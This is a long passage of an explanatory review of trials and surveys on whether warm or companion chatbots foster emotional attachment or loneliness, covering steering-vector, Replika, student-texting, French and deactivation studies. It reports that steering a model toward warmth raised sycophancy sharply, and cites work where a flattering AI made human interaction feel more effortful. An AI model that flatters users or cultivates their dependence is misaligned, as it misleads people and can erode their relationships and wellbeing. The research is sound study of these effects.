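Here *A* stands for the model's activations, *v* for the vector and *λ* for the dose. When *λ* is 1, the researchers add the vector and the model becomes very warm. When *λ* is −1, they subtract it and the model becomes cold and formal, and when *λ* is 0, the model behaves as usual. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download and alter in this way.

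To find the vector, the team had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, to the same message. A training program then adjusted *v* until adding it made the warm replies more probable and subtracting it made the cold ones more probable. Leaving out some technical details, the program tries to make this quantity large for each pair:

*d* × (log [*P*<sub>steered</sub>(warm) / *P*(warm)] − log [*P*<sub>steered</sub>(cold) / *P*(cold)])

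*P* is the probability that the model would write the reply, and *d* is 1 when the program adds the vector and −1 when it subtracts it. Suppose adding the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one. The quantity is then log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. If subtracting the vector does the reverse, the part in brackets is −1.39, and multiplying by *d* = −1 gives 1.39 again. A vector therefore has to work in both directions to score well.

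Kirk and colleagues call the warm behaviour "relationship-seeking". It includes humour, displays of personality and emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, gradual self-disclosure and signs of being invested in the user. Most of these are things a talkative new friend does, and only the last has much to do with listening.

Before the main trial, 297 people rated conversations at different steering strengths. The chatbot seemed steadily warmer as *λ* rose, and it stayed coherent. Steering was harder for users to undo than written instructions. In simulated conversations, a user asked the chatbot partway through to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. Strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models with only written instructions moved by about 4. With written instructions alone, participants who disliked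 a cold chatbot could have talked it into being warm during a month-long trial.

As a side effect, the vector increased sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In tests, the rate of sycophancy rose from 37 to 89 percent as the dose went from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People who grew attached to the warm versions may have been responding partly to being agreed with.

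The main trial had 2,026 participants, chosen to match the UK's adult population in age, gender and race. Each talked to one of five versions of the chatbot, with *λ* set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed their personal and emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session with the chatbot and answered questions again about a month later, bringing the total to 3,532 participants.

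### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

Addiction research distinguishes liking something (getting pleasure from it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it again). Smokers, for example, may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with chatbots.

To measure liking, participants rated how likeable and how engaging the chatbot was, from 0 to 100, after every conversation. The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each week, participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This sadness is close to the distress in the definition of emotional dependence, though it isn't quite the same as being driven to start another conversation.

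After the first conversation, people rated the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so at least half of the narrowing came from people getting used to a cold chatbot. A trial of only the warm versions would have shown only the slight decline. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful.

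Sadness, by contrast, averaged 6 points higher over the month with the warm versions. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with warmer versions.

Kirk and colleagues see this as a sign that wanting the chatbot was becoming less tied to liking it. But most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The phrase "finished this week" meant a break until Monday in the second week but a permanent end in the fourth. The final answers still matter, because a study of dependence should look for distress at losing access, but they don't show a craving that grew steadily from week to week.

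The researchers also grouped participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness about stopping had risen or fallen. Both rose for 45 percent and both fell for 18 percent. For 14 percent, liking rose while sadness fell. The remaining 23 percent liked the chatbot less but became sadder about stopping, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of "dependency formation". This pattern was more common with the warm versions, by about one extra person in every 23. The difference was one extra person in every 11 between people who had emotional conversations with a warm version and those who discussed politics with a cold one.

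The name is too strong because the method counted only the direction of each change, not its size. A participant whose sadness went from 10 to 12 and whose liking went from 80 to 79 (invented numbers) would be in this group. The result is useful for comparing versions, but it doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of people become dependent on a chatbot within a month.

### More warmth, up to a point

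People felt 10 points more understood by the warm versions than by the cold ones. The warm versions also slightly increased people's reliance on the chatbot, by nearly 3 points, and their comfort with sharing personal thoughts, by 2.5 points. Comfort with sharing was high with every version, averaging 68 out of 100, while the other signs of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. A cold chatbot evidently puts few people off confiding, which fits the idea that people confide in a machine because nobody is there to judge them.

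Participants felt less understood over the month, even as their sadness about stopping grew. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that feeling heard leads to dependence. An early impression of being understood could still create an attachment that outlasts it, but on average, the growing attachment can't have come from a growing sense of being understood.

Liking, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at around *λ* = 0.5 and were lower at *λ* = 1. The researchers compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people may feel at a robot that looks almost human. Another possible explanation is that people find it irritating when a chatbot claims to have had a childhood. To see where ordinary chatbots fall on this curve, the team had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was at about *λ* = 0.27, and scores had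 been rising by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. Since liking and attachment peak at about the same *λ*, a company that tunes its chatbot to people's first impressions could unintentionally end up close to the version people become most attached to.

Questionnaire answers can reflect politeness as well as feeling, so Kirk and colleagues also tested whether participants would spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot. At the end, they told everyone that the servers would shut down and that participants could either say goodbye or leave at once for the same pay. Forty-four percent stayed, and they reported much more sadness than those who left (66 points against 36).

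Nass thought people follow social habits with computers, so he would have expected some people to say goodbye even if they felt nothing. Many did say goodbye to even the coldest version, and the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. People who had used the chatbot for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as those in the single-session study. Since 44 percent of the month-long users said goodbye, this suggests that about 28 percent did after one session. The researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

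Warmth also increased the ELIZA effect. People who used the warm versions rated the chatbot 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and their ratings of how conscious AI seemed were 11 points higher. Their belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings rose by 5 points, though most participants still didn't believe it. The single-session study found no such change in belief a month later. A chatbot's manner can therefore make people more attached to it and more likely to see a mind in it. The trial can't show whether seeing a mind caused any of the attachment, because it randomized only the chatbot's manner.

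### Mood and wellbeing

Talking to a warm version improved people's mood slightly more than talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. After a month, emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was the same in both groups. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small effect in either direction. Social health was also about the same.

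This is some of the best evidence that attachment can grow without any matching benefit, and it counts equally against the claim that warmth harms people within a month. But the social health score needs careful interpretation because it combined the UCLA loneliness questions with the Lubben questions about relatives and friends. If a warm chatbot made people feel less lonely but see fewer friends, the two changes could cancel out.

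The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the chatbot's manner. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in the single-session study, those who had emotional conversations were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were apparently somewhat better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. This interpretation relies on comparing two studies to which people were not randomly assigned. Neither team randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, whereas Guingrich and Graziano did in their smaller trial of 183 people.

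### Why the trials disagree

The two trials lasted equally long and required similar amounts of conversation, so time doesn't explain why only one found an effect of the chatbot's design.

| | Fang and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they varied | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and the topic | Five levels of warmth, the topic, and memory |
| How they varied it | Written instructions and the switch from text to voice | A vector added to the model's activations |
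| Main comparison of manner | Engaging voice with a neutral voice or ordinary ChatGPT | Deliberately warm with deliberately cold |
| Participants per side | About 327 in each mode | About 800 |
| Length and use | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday |
| Main measure of attachment | Questionnaire on needing the chatbot and distress without it | Weekly rating of sadness that the conversations were over |
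| Effect of manner | None detected | More attachment, no change in wellbeing |

The most likely reason is that the contrast was too small. Ordinary ChatGPT isn't cold, and if its manner was near the typical value for 2025, making it more engaging would have moved it along the flat top of Kirk's curve, where attachment hardly changes. Written instructions also change warmth less than steering does. When Kirk's team used them to adjust GPT-4o, the model in Fang's trial, its warmth score changed by 0.78 points for a step that changed the steered model's score by 2.39. That test didn't involve voices, and nobody has measured Fang's two voices on the same scale, so this explanation is partly a guess.

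The measures also differ. A participant can rate her sadness on a Friday afternoon at 45 out of 100 and still deny, on Fang's scale, that she needs the chatbot, so both results could be right. A warm manner may make people somewhat sadder to stop using the chatbot without making them dependent in the full sense.

Fang and colleagues might also have missed an early effect. They first measured dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week, and their March analysis adjusted for that score, so any attachment formed in that week would have counted as part of the starting point. In Kirk's trial, participants' view of the chatbot as a friend or a tool had formed by the end of the first week and changed little afterwards.

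Neither trial is a good test of what people do when left to themselves. Kirk's participants talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule for pay, so the trial couldn't show whether warmth would have brought them back more often. It could only measure intentions, and people who had used the warm versions rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

### Warmth or listening

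An engaging voice combines responsiveness with energy and tone, and the steering vector combines interest in the user with jokes, invented memories and flattery. Neither comparison isolates the effect of better paraphrasing or better questions.

The memory condition in Kirk's trial is a closer test, because it varied a single listening cue. For half the participants, a program summarized each conversation and gave the summaries to the chatbot, with instructions to use them. The other half used a chatbot that started afresh every day. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's apparent memory of earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 with the summaries and 33 without. But memory made no difference to how much they liked the chatbot or to their wellbeing, and Kirk and colleagues describe its other effects as mostly null. It moved ratings of the chatbot 3 points towards "friend"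 and made AI seem slightly more conscious.

A chatbot's recall of earlier conversations may matter more outside a trial. These participants chose from lists of topics and had talked for perhaps three hours in total by the end, so the chatbot had much less to remember than one that someone has talked to throughout a divorce. Still, this is the only direct test of a listening cue over several weeks in either trial, and the cue had a much smaller effect than general warmth.

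Participants could mistake a chatbot's warmth for memory, which is a sign of attention. Among participants whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warm version rated its memory 13 points higher than those with a cold one.

### Lonely participants

Both trials recruited from the general public, and the effects they report for the chatbot's manner are averages across all participants. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial started out moderately lonely, averaging 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4. Those who were lonelier at the start were also much lonelier than the others at the end, but this shows only that loneliness persists.

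Both teams measured loneliness and social contact at the start, so they have the data to test whether a chatbot's manner affects lonelier people more. But if the sample is split in half, the difference between the effects in the two halves is about twice as uncertain as the overall effect, so even Kirk's trial could miss a modest extra risk to lonely people.

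## Trials that compare a chatbot with a person, a diary or another activity

Fang's and Kirk's teams compared one version of a chatbot with another, so their trials can't show whether participants would have been better off doing something else. Other researchers have compared talking to a chatbot with playing word games, keeping a diary, texting a fellow student or carrying on as usual. Depending on the trial, the chatbot users ended up less lonely than the other participants, lonelier, or about as lonely.

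### Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people aged 18 to 72 either to chat with Replika about whatever they liked or to play Wordle and two similar word games from the New York Times. Participants did this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days and sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. The games make a good comparison because they also involve typing alone on a phone or computer, with something new every day. The 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games, did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

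The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with 18 questions about friendships, family and belonging. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would often have missed a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so it is good evidence only against a large effect, in either direction.

The choice of comparison also affects which harms a trial can detect. If ten minutes with Replika replaced a phone call to a friend, ten minutes of Wordle probably would have too, so any harm from lost time would be the same in both groups and would not show up in the results. The trial tests whether conversation with a companion chatbot helps or harms people more than a puzzle does.

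For security, the researchers also asked the Replika users not to tell the chatbot anything sensitive or identifying. This sensible precaution limited the self-disclosure that is supposed to lead to attachment.

The groups did differ in their desire to connect. In each survey, participants rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (extremely). After one week the Replika users averaged 1.95 and the players 1.46. The gap was about the same after two weeks, but by the last day there was no significant difference. The questions don't mention people, so participants who wanted someone to talk to may have been thinking of Replika, though Guingrich and Graziano describe the earlier gap as a greater desire to connect with other people.

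### Who saw a mind in the chatbot

Lonelier participants in this trial did not see more of a mind in the chatbot, although Epley's theory, which attributes anthropomorphism to a lack of company, predicts that they would. Loneliness on the first day had a rank correlation of 0.03 with anthropomorphism over the following three weeks, compared with 0.40 for the desire to connect. (A rank correlation compares people's order on two scales instead of their exact scores.) Participants also anthropomorphized the word games to some extent, perhaps as opponents, but those with a stronger desire to connect did so no more than the others.

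With 78 Replika users, a correlation of 0.03 with loneliness is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.25, so a weak link remains possible. The link with the desire to connect is clearer, and participants rated that desire before they knew which task they would get, so the assigned task could not have influenced their ratings.

In an exploratory analysis, attitudes to AI also predicted anthropomorphism. The researchers looked for the best predictors among 29 characteristics measured on the first day, and the more conservative of their two statistical models selected six. Five were opinions about AI, such as whether it has agency, and the sixth was the desire to connect. People who already thought of AI as a kind of agent, or who expected good things from it, tended to see more human traits in Replika.

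### Reported impact and dependence

Guingrich and Graziano also asked whether seeing a mind in Replika affected people's lives. Participants rated how harmful or helpful their daily task had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends, from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. The researchers measured impact as each answer's distance from 4, so "moderately harmful" (2) and "moderately helpful" (6) both counted as 2.

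People who anthropomorphized Replika more reported a larger impact, with a correlation of 0.52. When the researchers distinguished harmful from helpful impact, people who anthropomorphized Replika more rated the impact as more helpful, and this correlation rose from 0.61 after one week to 0.71 after three.

Their mediation analysis joins these findings together. Path *a* runs from the desire to connect to anthropomorphism, and path *b* from anthropomorphism to the size of the reported impact:

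*a* × *b* = 0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

The indirect effect has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.33 and makes up a little over half of the total link between wanting company and reporting an impact. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that anthropomorphism is a key mechanism by which chatbots affect people's social lives, and suggest this may be cause for concern.

The word games make this conclusion less convincing. Among the players, path *b* was 0.31, practically the same as for Replika. People who saw human traits in a crossword also tended to report that the crossword had affected their relationships. Some people may give higher ratings to everything, or enthusiasm for a task may raise both scores. Only path *a* was clearly different, at 0.08 for the games. So the trial supports the claim that wanting company makes people see more of a mind in a chatbot, but gives much less support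 to the claim that seeing a mind then changes their lives. Participants also answered the questions on anthropomorphism and impact in the same surveys, so feeling an impact could have led them to see the chatbot as more human. For example, a woman who felt that Replika had helped her get on with her sister might then have started to think of it that way.

Reported impact is also very different from emotional dependence. Someone who rates Replika as moderately helpful for family relationships may have used it to rehearse a difficult conversation and may not miss it afterwards. Someone else may need it every night and truthfully report that it has made no difference to her relationships. The reported help was also not reflected in social health scores, which were no better or worse among participants who anthropomorphized Replika more.

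### Vulnerable users, and use after the trial

To test whether vulnerable people were affected more, the researchers divided the Replika users into two groups by their mental health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). The 31 more vulnerable participants reported no greater impact than the other 47. With groups this small, the study could detect only differences of roughly two thirds of a standard deviation or more. It again measured reported impact, so the result doesn't show whether vulnerable users are more likely to become dependent.

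Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered another survey. Of the Replika users, 22 percent had kept using it after the trial, compared with 62 percent of the players. By then, six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that this complicates the view that companions are inherently addictive.

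This holds, at least for people who try a companion because a researcher pays them to. People who download one on their own have presumably felt some need for it. Continued use also measures habit, not need. People who keep playing Wordle, for example, are not usually considered dependent on it. The six remaining Replika users are more relevant to the question of risk than the average is, but they are too few to study.

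Guingrich and Graziano describe another trial, by Chandra and colleagues (2025), that did measure dependence. For five weeks, 89 people used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot for social and emotional conversation, while 60 others used AI and the internet as they normally would. The chatbot group was encouraged to spend at least ten minutes a day on the chatbot. They became more attached to it but not more dependent on it, and they reported enjoying other people's company more as the weeks went by.

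### A fellow student, a chatbot or one sentence a day

In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of British Columbia recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left their old friends behind and haven't yet made new ones. For two weeks, a third of the students texted another first-year student chosen at random, a third texted a chatbot named Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a diary.

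Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the team designed the chatbot Sam to be an ideal friend and instructed it to listen actively, validate feelings and express care without judging. Students exchanged eight to ten messages a day on average, whether their partner was Sam or a person.

Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop at about nine percent. Gizmodo reports some improvement among Sam's users too, but they ended the two weeks no less lonely than the diary writers. With about 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a benefit from Sam of less than about 0.4 standard deviations.

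Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. De Freitas and colleagues found similar short-term relief after each session with Jessie. The relief did not build into a lasting improvement in either study.

The researchers also analysed the messages and found that Sam expressed more empathy and engagement than the human partners. If these listening cues were what reduces loneliness, Sam's users should have benefited most. Li's explanation is that students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a person, and so missed the experience of mattering to someone else. This is plausible and fits what Smith and colleagues wrote about the lack of mutuality, but the researchers didn't test it by varying how much support students could give.

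A simpler explanation is that each student in the human group gained an acquaintance on the same campus, who could invite them to a study group or say hello in the corridor. Petrova reports that the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and that a third of the participants in this group exchanged contact details at the end. A new acquaintance ought to improve a student's score on a loneliness questionnaire. In De Freitas's experiment, where the human partner was an anonymous online worker whom participants would not meet again, a chatbot did as well as a person.

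The chance of meeting again is one of the advantages of talking to people, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does limit the advice that follows from the result. Texting a stranger in another country might not work as well, and a housebound person can't easily be paired with someone nearby. The students were also not very lonely to begin with. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, said that students have many opportunities to meet people and that AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. Her team also cautions that the trial doesn't show that chatbots are harmful.

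### Twelve thousand people in France

A much larger trial did find harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, half in each group, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Participants asked to talk to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family, even though they rated the conversations as pleasant.

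The abstract reports the direction of these changes, but a trial this large can detect changes too small to matter. In their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers calculated that 8,000 completed questionnaires would usually be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. One of their loneliness measures adds up three answers and runs from 3 to 9. If its standard deviation were 1.7 points (an invented figure), an effect of that size would be about 0.1 points, equivalent to one person in ten changing a single answer from "hardly ever" to "some of the time".

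On the other hand, the conversations themselves could have a larger effect than the trial reports, because Fréget and colleagues planned to compare everyone they had asked to have them with everyone they hadn't, whether or not people complied. If the request led 40 people in every 100 to take up daily conversations and changed nothing for the other 60, an average change of 0.04 standard deviations would mean a change of 0.1 among those 40. The researchers report that the request substantially raised personal and emotional use of AI. Participants counted their own days of conversation, and according to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers never saw what anyone wrote.

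The researchers expected about a fifth of participants to drop out. Dropout would bias the result if, for example, people who enjoyed the conversations were less likely to fill in the final questionnaire. In a pilot study with 1,000 people, the AI group was no more likely to drop out than the others, which is reassuring.

#### What might have made people lonelier

The plan set out two pairs of opposing predictions. Personal conversations might help people reflect on their feelings, or might encourage them to dwell on their problems. They might also give people the confidence to see others, or might take the place of seeing others. The results supported the pessimistic prediction in each pair. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with an AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone a little less inclined to call a friend or go out to dinner.

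It's hard to tell whether the AI was responsible, because the control group didn't have to think about their experiences, feelings and concerns every day for four weeks, as the other group did. Perhaps anyone who spends a month examining their worries becomes slightly gloomier, whether they use a chatbot or a notebook. A third group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would have tested this. Being told to confide in a machine might also make some people wonder why they have nobody else to tell.

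Another possible reason is that the researchers assigned the conversations to people who hadn't sought them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to choose a human or an AI for a five-minute conversation about an emotional experience, then assigned them one or the other at random. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. The AI group in the French trial must have included many people who would rather have talked to a friend. The trial is therefore good evidence of what would happen if a health service recommended daily AI conversations to everyone, but weaker evidence about people who choose them.

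Some independent evidence supports the idea that AI takes the place of other people. Shi and colleagues also analysed the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang's team and found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which 1,400 American adults either discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, challenging or neutral AI or had no AI sessions. The finding in its title fits Fréget's suspicion about grievances, because an AI that always takes your side makes a friend who sometimes disagrees with you seem like hard work.

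Nicholas Epley gave Osmonbekov a different explanation, that talking with a chatbot doesn't make people feel known. The French trial doesn't test this, because feeling known was not among its planned outcomes. De Freitas's participants did feel heard by a chatbot in the laboratory.

### Five months with Replika

The trial with the loneliest participants had the most favourable result. Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo recruited 120 severely lonely students in China and randomly assigned some of them to use Replika for psychological support and help with their studies. The Replika users and the control group started with similar scores. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* that the Replika users were less lonely and less socially anxious than the control group after one, three and five months. They also rated themselves as more resilient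 and more capable in social situations.

Members of the control group attended mental health education events and could use counselling rooms and online counselling. The researchers also encouraged teachers to talk to them more and pay attention to their psychological needs. The result therefore looks impressive at first, because Replika seems to have done better than a university's whole support service.

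But the Replika users followed a detailed plan. They regularly told the chatbot how they felt, had deep conversations with it and completed its psychological assessments. The control group mostly had services that were optional, and lonely, anxious students may well not go to see a counsellor. The trial therefore compared a structured programme with a looser offer of help. A programme in which students wrote down their feelings and met a tutor every week might have worked as well as Replika. To find out what the chatbot added, the researchers would have needed to give the control group an equally demanding plan without it.

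Participants also almost certainly knew which group was getting the new treatment. Hedrih points out that they may have reported what they thought the researchers expected. Loneliness, anxiety and social confidence were all self-reported, so this could have affected every result.

Even if the benefit is real, the trial does not show whether it came with dependence. The students were still supposed to be using Replika each time the researchers measured their loneliness. The lower scores could mean that they had made friends or that they now counted Replika as a friend, and only in the second case would they suffer if the app closed down. Their improved social confidence suggests that they had made friends, but a count of the people each student saw would have been better evidence. A survey a month after the students had stopped using Replika could have shown whether the benefit lasted.

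### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid existing users to stop. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites to help them do so.

Those who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also saw more people in person (0.18) and reported more social support (0.10). Two weeks after the study ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16.

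These effects are small but surprising, because hardly anyone in the trial was using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84 percent of participants, and only about 3 percent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. In their comments, some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked the AI. If that explains the change, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier without seeming to listen or producing the ELIZA effect, simply by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone else.

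The trial also took the chatbot away, which should reveal dependence. Participants' emotional state didn't change significantly. But everyone had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, and a person who depended heavily on a chatbot would probably have refused.

Some of the difference in loneliness may be due to the design. Participants knew what they were giving up, and may have made plans to fill the time. Those who abstained for two weeks could earn a bonus of $80, while the others could earn less than $6. This may be why 14 percent of the abstaining group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26 percent of the others. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the difference in dropout statistically and got similar results, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about the people who left.

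### Why the results differ

The trials differ in so many ways at once that no single difference can explain their results.

| Trial | Participants | AI group | Comparison | Length | Loneliness in the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 adults | Replika, 10 minutes a day | Word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference |
| Li and colleagues | 296 first-year students | Supportive chatbot | Fellow student, or a one-sentence diary | 2 weeks | Same as with the diary; only the human partner reduced it |
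| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | Daily personal conversation with any AI tool | Life as usual | 4 weeks | Higher |
| Lu and Guo | 120 severely lonely students | Replika, with a detailed plan | Ordinary student support | 5 months | Lower |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | Usual use after one day off | Two weeks without AI | 2 weeks | Slightly higher |

A harm of 0.1 standard deviations, like the one Zhao's team found, is too small to detect in a trial with 80 or 100 people per group. The null results of the two smaller trials are therefore compatible with either a slight increase or a slight decrease in loneliness. Only Lu and Guo's result conflicts with the others, because a trial with 120 participants can detect only a fairly large benefit.

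Duration is a poor explanation for that, because Lu and Guo had already found a benefit after one month, about as long as the French trial lasted. The choice of product doesn't explain it either, because Guingrich and Graziano also used Replika and found no benefit. How people used the chatbot may matter more, since one trial gave students a plan for talking about their feelings and the other asked participants to keep sensitive matters to themselves.

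The comparison probably explains more. The French trial compared using a chatbot with ordinary life, which for most people includes dinners with friends, while Guingrich and Graziano's compared it with a screen game. A chatbot with the same effect on everyone could therefore look harmful in the first trial and harmless in the second. A control group also helps show which changes would have happened anyway. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of the wellbeing app Flourish, students' loneliness fell over the semester with or without the app, as one would expect when people settle in. It fell more steeply among those with the app, so this trial also found a benefit, but without a control group the whole decline would have looked like an effect of the app.

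The remaining possible explanation is that the trials' participants differed. Chatbots may help severely lonely people, who have little company to lose, and slightly harm everyone else. The pattern across the trials fits this explanation, but it also fits the idea that structured programmes help and casual chatting doesn't. To separate the two, researchers need to give lonely and less lonely people the same chatbot in the same trial and compare the effects.

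Fréget and colleagues planned such a comparison, and theirs is the only trial large enough to detect a modest difference. With 8,000 questionnaires, split in half by initial loneliness, it should usually detect a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations between the halves. However, they set the dividing line at 5 on the scale from 3 to 9. A person reaches that score by feeling left out and short of companionship "some of the time", as many people with busy social lives do. Even a clear result would apply to the lonelier half of the French public, few of whom are severely lonely or see almost nobody.

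## Surveys, long-term panels and chat records

In most of these trials, researchers decided who would talk to a chatbot and for how long. Surveys and chat records cover people who chose to use one, including some who talk to it for hours a day, so dependence should be easier to find among them. But people who choose a companion chatbot may already differ from people who don't. For example, an unhappy user may have been unhappy before downloading the app.

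Suppose a survey finds that people who confide in a chatbot are unhappier than other people. Distress may have given them more to confide, loneliness may have led them to the chatbot, or the chatbot may have taken up time they used to spend with friends. The chatbot is a cause of the unhappiness only in the last case.

### How rare signs of reliance are

Few users of a general chatbot show signs of emotional reliance. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes a 2025 study in which Jason Phang of OpenAI and his colleagues used language models to search for such signs in roughly 3 million voice conversations, collected from 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT over three months. They searched for five broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence, and for 20 narrower signs, such as seeking support or using a pet name. The great majority of conversations contained no emotional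 signs, and even among heavy users, a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users and 0.03 percent of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this amounts to about 1.2 million people. Most of their messages didn't show these signs. If they sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages showed possible signs of attachment, and if they sent five times as many, about one in 25 did.

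When a sign is this rare, even a small error rate in the classifier can greatly distort the figure. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand (a hypothetical rate), those mistakes would make up two thirds of the 0.15 percent. The classifier also misses attachment that people don't put into words. Someone who lies awake when the chatbot is down, for example, may never mention it in a chat. The figure is therefore a rough count of people who express attachment in a particular week, and the number who are dependent could be higher or lower.

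Far more people use chatbots socially than show attachment to them. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year. In each survey, between 26 and 30 percent said they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Social purposes included asking for advice on life decisions, which many people do without thinking of the chatbot as company.

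### What people say they want and what they type

On Character.AI, users talk to characters that they or other users have created, such as fictional heroes, therapists and romantic partners. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used it for more than a month. Only 11.8 percent chose companionship as their main reason for using it, rather than entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords, 51 percent used terms such as "friend" or "partner".

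The gap is wider in the chat records. Participants could share their chats for an extra $20, and 237 of them provided 4,664 conversations. One language model summarized each conversation in at most two sentences, and another sorted the summaries by topic. Users sought emotional or social support in 80.3 percent of the conversations, and 68.0 percent contained romantic or intimate role-play.

People evidently use these chatbots for company more than they say, but the true figure is hard to determine. The first question gives too low a figure because people who came for both fun and company had to pick one. The second probably gives too high a figure because two of its four example answers were relationships. The examples were "friend, system, partner, tool", according to the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026).

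Another problem with the chat records is that much of what people type on Character.AI is fiction. In one conversation in the emotional support category, a user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy in an ongoing conflict, which sounds more like a character in a fantasy story than a person with a problem. People who checked samples of the models' summaries and categories nearly always agreed with them, but it can be hard even for a person to tell whether a role-play is about the user's troubles or a character's. Participants also chose which conversations to share, and those who took part were unhappier and more comfortable confiding in chatbots than those who didn't.

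### Disclosure and wellbeing

Zhang and colleagues measured self-disclosure by asking people how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "It is easier to disclose personal information to a character chatbot". These statements measure how comfortable people feel confiding rather than how much they confide. A user could agree with all seven without ever having told a chatbot anything very personal.

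The intensity score combines seven answers. Two are the time spent chatting each day and the number of chatbots the person could talk to about private matters. The other five are ratings of statements about how large a place chatbots have in the person's life. One of these statements, "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available", is close to the definition of emotional dependence. So the score mixes frequent use with disclosure and dependence, and the survey has no separate measure of dependence.

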